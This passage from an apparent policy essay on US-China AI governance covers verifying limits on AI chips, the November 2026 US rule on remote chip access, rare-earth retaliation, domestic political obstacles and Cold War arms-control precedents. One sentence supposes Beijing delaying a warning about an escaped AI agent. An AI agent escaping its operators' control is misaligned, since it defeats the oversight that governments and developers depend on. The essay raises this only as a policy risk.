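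Meters inside chips could solve some of these problems. In one design, each chip receives an allowance that shrinks as it calculates, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless it gets a new license. Spreading 10,000 small security circuits across an H100 would use less than 1% of its transistors. But Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such systems and another four years to deploy enough of them. If work had begun when he published in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034.

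The chip might also hide functions that its buyer doesn't know about. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. Beijing is unlikely to trust an American off switch in its data centers. Ansari argues that treaty hardware needs only to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, and that this is easier than making a chip no state can break into.

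Hardware checks would not detect better algorithms, which let a developer build the same model with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some research and using interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions. Such sources are likely to be more common in the United States, where an employee can go to a newspaper or Congress, than in China, where doing so could mean prison.

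Several imperfect detection methods can together make cheating risky. If four independent methods each had a 40% chance of finding a secret project within a year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would find it in that time. The real chance would be lower, because a state that can fool one method may know how to fool others.

The more serious objection is that verification makes even honest states more vulnerable to attack. A registry precise enough to find a hidden data center would also be a list of targets in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject arms control agreements because monitoring close enough to catch cheating would also help an enemy plan an attack.

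### Few chipmakers or many?

Verification also conflicts with the effort to spread chip production. Scher and colleagues' plan for tracking new chips depends on a concentrated supply chain, and they warn that tracking will become harder as the supply chain becomes less concentrated. Today, inspectors could count most of the world's advanced AI chips by watching a few factories and packaging plants. If 20 producers in 12 countries made these chips, inspectors would need the consent of more governments and could more easily miss a hidden production line.

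Some draft agreements would restrict who can make chips. Scher and colleagues want export controls on chipmaking materials and machines, which would tend to keep production where it is now. Ansari describes a proposed Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country such as India, which joined Pax Silica while building a chip industry, would have good reason to object, and China would see such an agreement as making its weakness permanent.

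Diversifying chip supply need not make chips much harder to count, because inspectors need production to be limited to a few companies but not to one place. A TSMC plant in Arizona reduces dependence on Taiwan, while TSMC still keeps the production records and ASML still supplies the most advanced machines. New chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus make counting harder, though a friendly government could require them to report their production.

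China's separate supply chain is the main obstacle to verifying a future limit on chips. No foreign government can count the processors that SMIC makes for Huawei, and every improvement in Chinese chipmaking machines reduces the share of world production that outsiders can track. American export controls add to the problem by pushing China to make its own chips. Ansari warns that chip production may not stay concentrated long enough for chip meters to be developed. Governments that are paying for new factories could reduce this risk by requiring them to report their output from the start and to adopt meters once the meters are ready.

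### How trade disputes enter safety talks

Chinese officials already discuss chips and AI safety together. On October 20, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry protested a U.S. order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in the same statement the ministry asked Washington to "make good use" of the two countries' AI dialogue.

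A larger dispute followed within a month. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and other neighboring countries grew to meet this demand. On November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, filed a rule that it said was meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits (BIS, 2026).

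The rule applies worldwide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally need licenses too. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a license, and that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

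The US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry had already called it "economic coercion" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

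BIS also maintains that such rentals had been illegal since 2023. Yet WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how long the United States would keep to the same interpretation of any promise about chips. The rule also creates part of a verification system by requiring suppliers to obtain records of who owns a data center's customers, but only Washington can use that system.

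The United States does license some chip sales directly to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to Mint, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected no change in this policy. He also said there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders because China was developing its own chips. Offering more H200s may therefore gain Washington little in a negotiation. Newer chips would be worth more to Beijing, but selling them would do more to strengthen Chinese AI.

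China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It said it would review case by case any exports for use in advanced chips or in AI with possible military applications. This came shortly after Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Both governments suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month.

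China's suspension runs until January 10, 2027. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, gives the same date for the end of the extended trade truce. The second round of AI talks is set for about six weeks before then, so officials working on incident warnings also have to consider what their ministers may need to concede on minerals.

### Should safety and trade be separate?

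One argument for keeping AI safety and trade separate is that a safety agreement tied to trade fails whenever either part does. If each part independently had an 80% chance of surviving a given year, the linked agreement would have a 64% chance. Linking them also gives each government a reason to withhold help it would otherwise have given. For example, Beijing might delay a warning about an escaped AI agent to get better terms on chips.

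The Cold War offers some support for keeping agreements separate from other disputes. In May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, which endangered Soviet ships, yet Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow that month and signed limits on nuclear weapons. Two years later Congress made trade benefits for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow withdrew from the trade agreement in 1975, and Jewish emigration fell well below its 1973 level. But separation has limits. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the next arms treaty, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

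The argument for bargaining over everything together is that the two governments want different things. Suppose a limit on AI training is worth 3 to Washington and −1 to Beijing, while easier access to chips is worth 3 to Beijing and −1 to Washington. Either proposal would fail on its own because one side would lose, but together they would leave each side 2 points better off. The leaders' earlier meetings in 2026 produced both trade arrangements and AI communication. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that easier subjects such as farm trade could also build trust.

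A binding limit on AI would restrict China while it was behind, so China would probably want something in return. If that were computing power, the chips would have to come under the agreement's monitoring, or supplying them would weaken the limit. An incident channel does not need such a trade, because both governments benefit from clearing up an accident, so it makes sense to protect the channel from disputes over chips and minerals.

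### Obstacles at home

Companies have a lot at stake in these negotiations. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats. Governments also depend on the industry for facts, because developers know the most about what their systems can do.

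Companies do not all want the same policy, though. Nvidia gains from selling to China, while American AI developers gain if their Chinese competitors cannot get its chips. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers benefit from American controls because the controls leave them fewer foreign competitors at home. Businesses in both countries could therefore resist an agreement that reopened trade.

Government departments disagree as well. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, but according to its own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. WilmerHale regards this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Mint reports that Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a company involved in a chip-smuggling investigation. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted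 by Global Times, blamed the rule partly on "departmental power struggles". A foreign government that sees such a dispute may wonder which department can make a promise and keep it. Chinese agencies probably disagree too, but they seldom do so in public.

American policy also changes with elections. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's officials published a global system of chip controls that same month, but it never came into use, and the November 2026 rule formally canceled it. A treaty would be harder to reverse, but it needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the United States can still leave a treaty it has ratified, as it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Morrison Foerster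 mentions predictions that Congress will examine the administration's chip policy intensely. A president who offered China better access to chips would have to defend the offer in Congress.

Military secrecy also makes a binding treaty difficult. Exempting military data centers would let a government move a forbidden training run into one, but including them would bring foreign inspectors into buildings where armed forces plan operations. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by letting hosts cover sensitive equipment while inspectors confirm what they came to check. Covering a computer would not hide what its records contain, so inspectors of AI data centers would need software that confirms the size of a training run without revealing its purpose.

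### When rivals have signed limits before

Rivals have usually agreed to limit what they could already monitor from outside. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

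The agreements of 1972 worked in a similar way. They limited missile launchers and defensive systems, which satellites could photograph, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries then added more. An AI treaty that limited only computing power would probably push developers toward better algorithms in the same way. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, so such a limit might delay superintelligence by years but could not prevent it indefinitely.

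Agreement has also been easier when neither side was far ahead. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until the new system was working. The Soviet Union, which had none, refused and built its own. Serious limits came only after Soviet missile forces had roughly caught up. Japan did accept unequal limits in the naval treaty of 1922, which held its battleship fleet to three-fifths the size of America's or Britain's. But Japanese leaders came to resent the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would withdraw.

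The current gap between American and Chinese AI makes a binding limit harder to negotiate. American officials may think they would be giving up their lead, while Chinese officials may think they would be accepting permanent second place. A narrower gap would ease both worries, but it could also intensify the race before it led to a treaty.

A frightening event can speed up negotiations. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and on the partial test ban two months after that. In 2026 alarm over Claude Mythos helped revive talks between Washington and Beijing, which have so far produced only a plan to exchange warnings. The test ban was also possible because both governments already had instruments that could detect a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometers away. Even if an AI accident frightened Washington and Beijing as much,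 they would not yet have a comparable way to check a limit on AI training.
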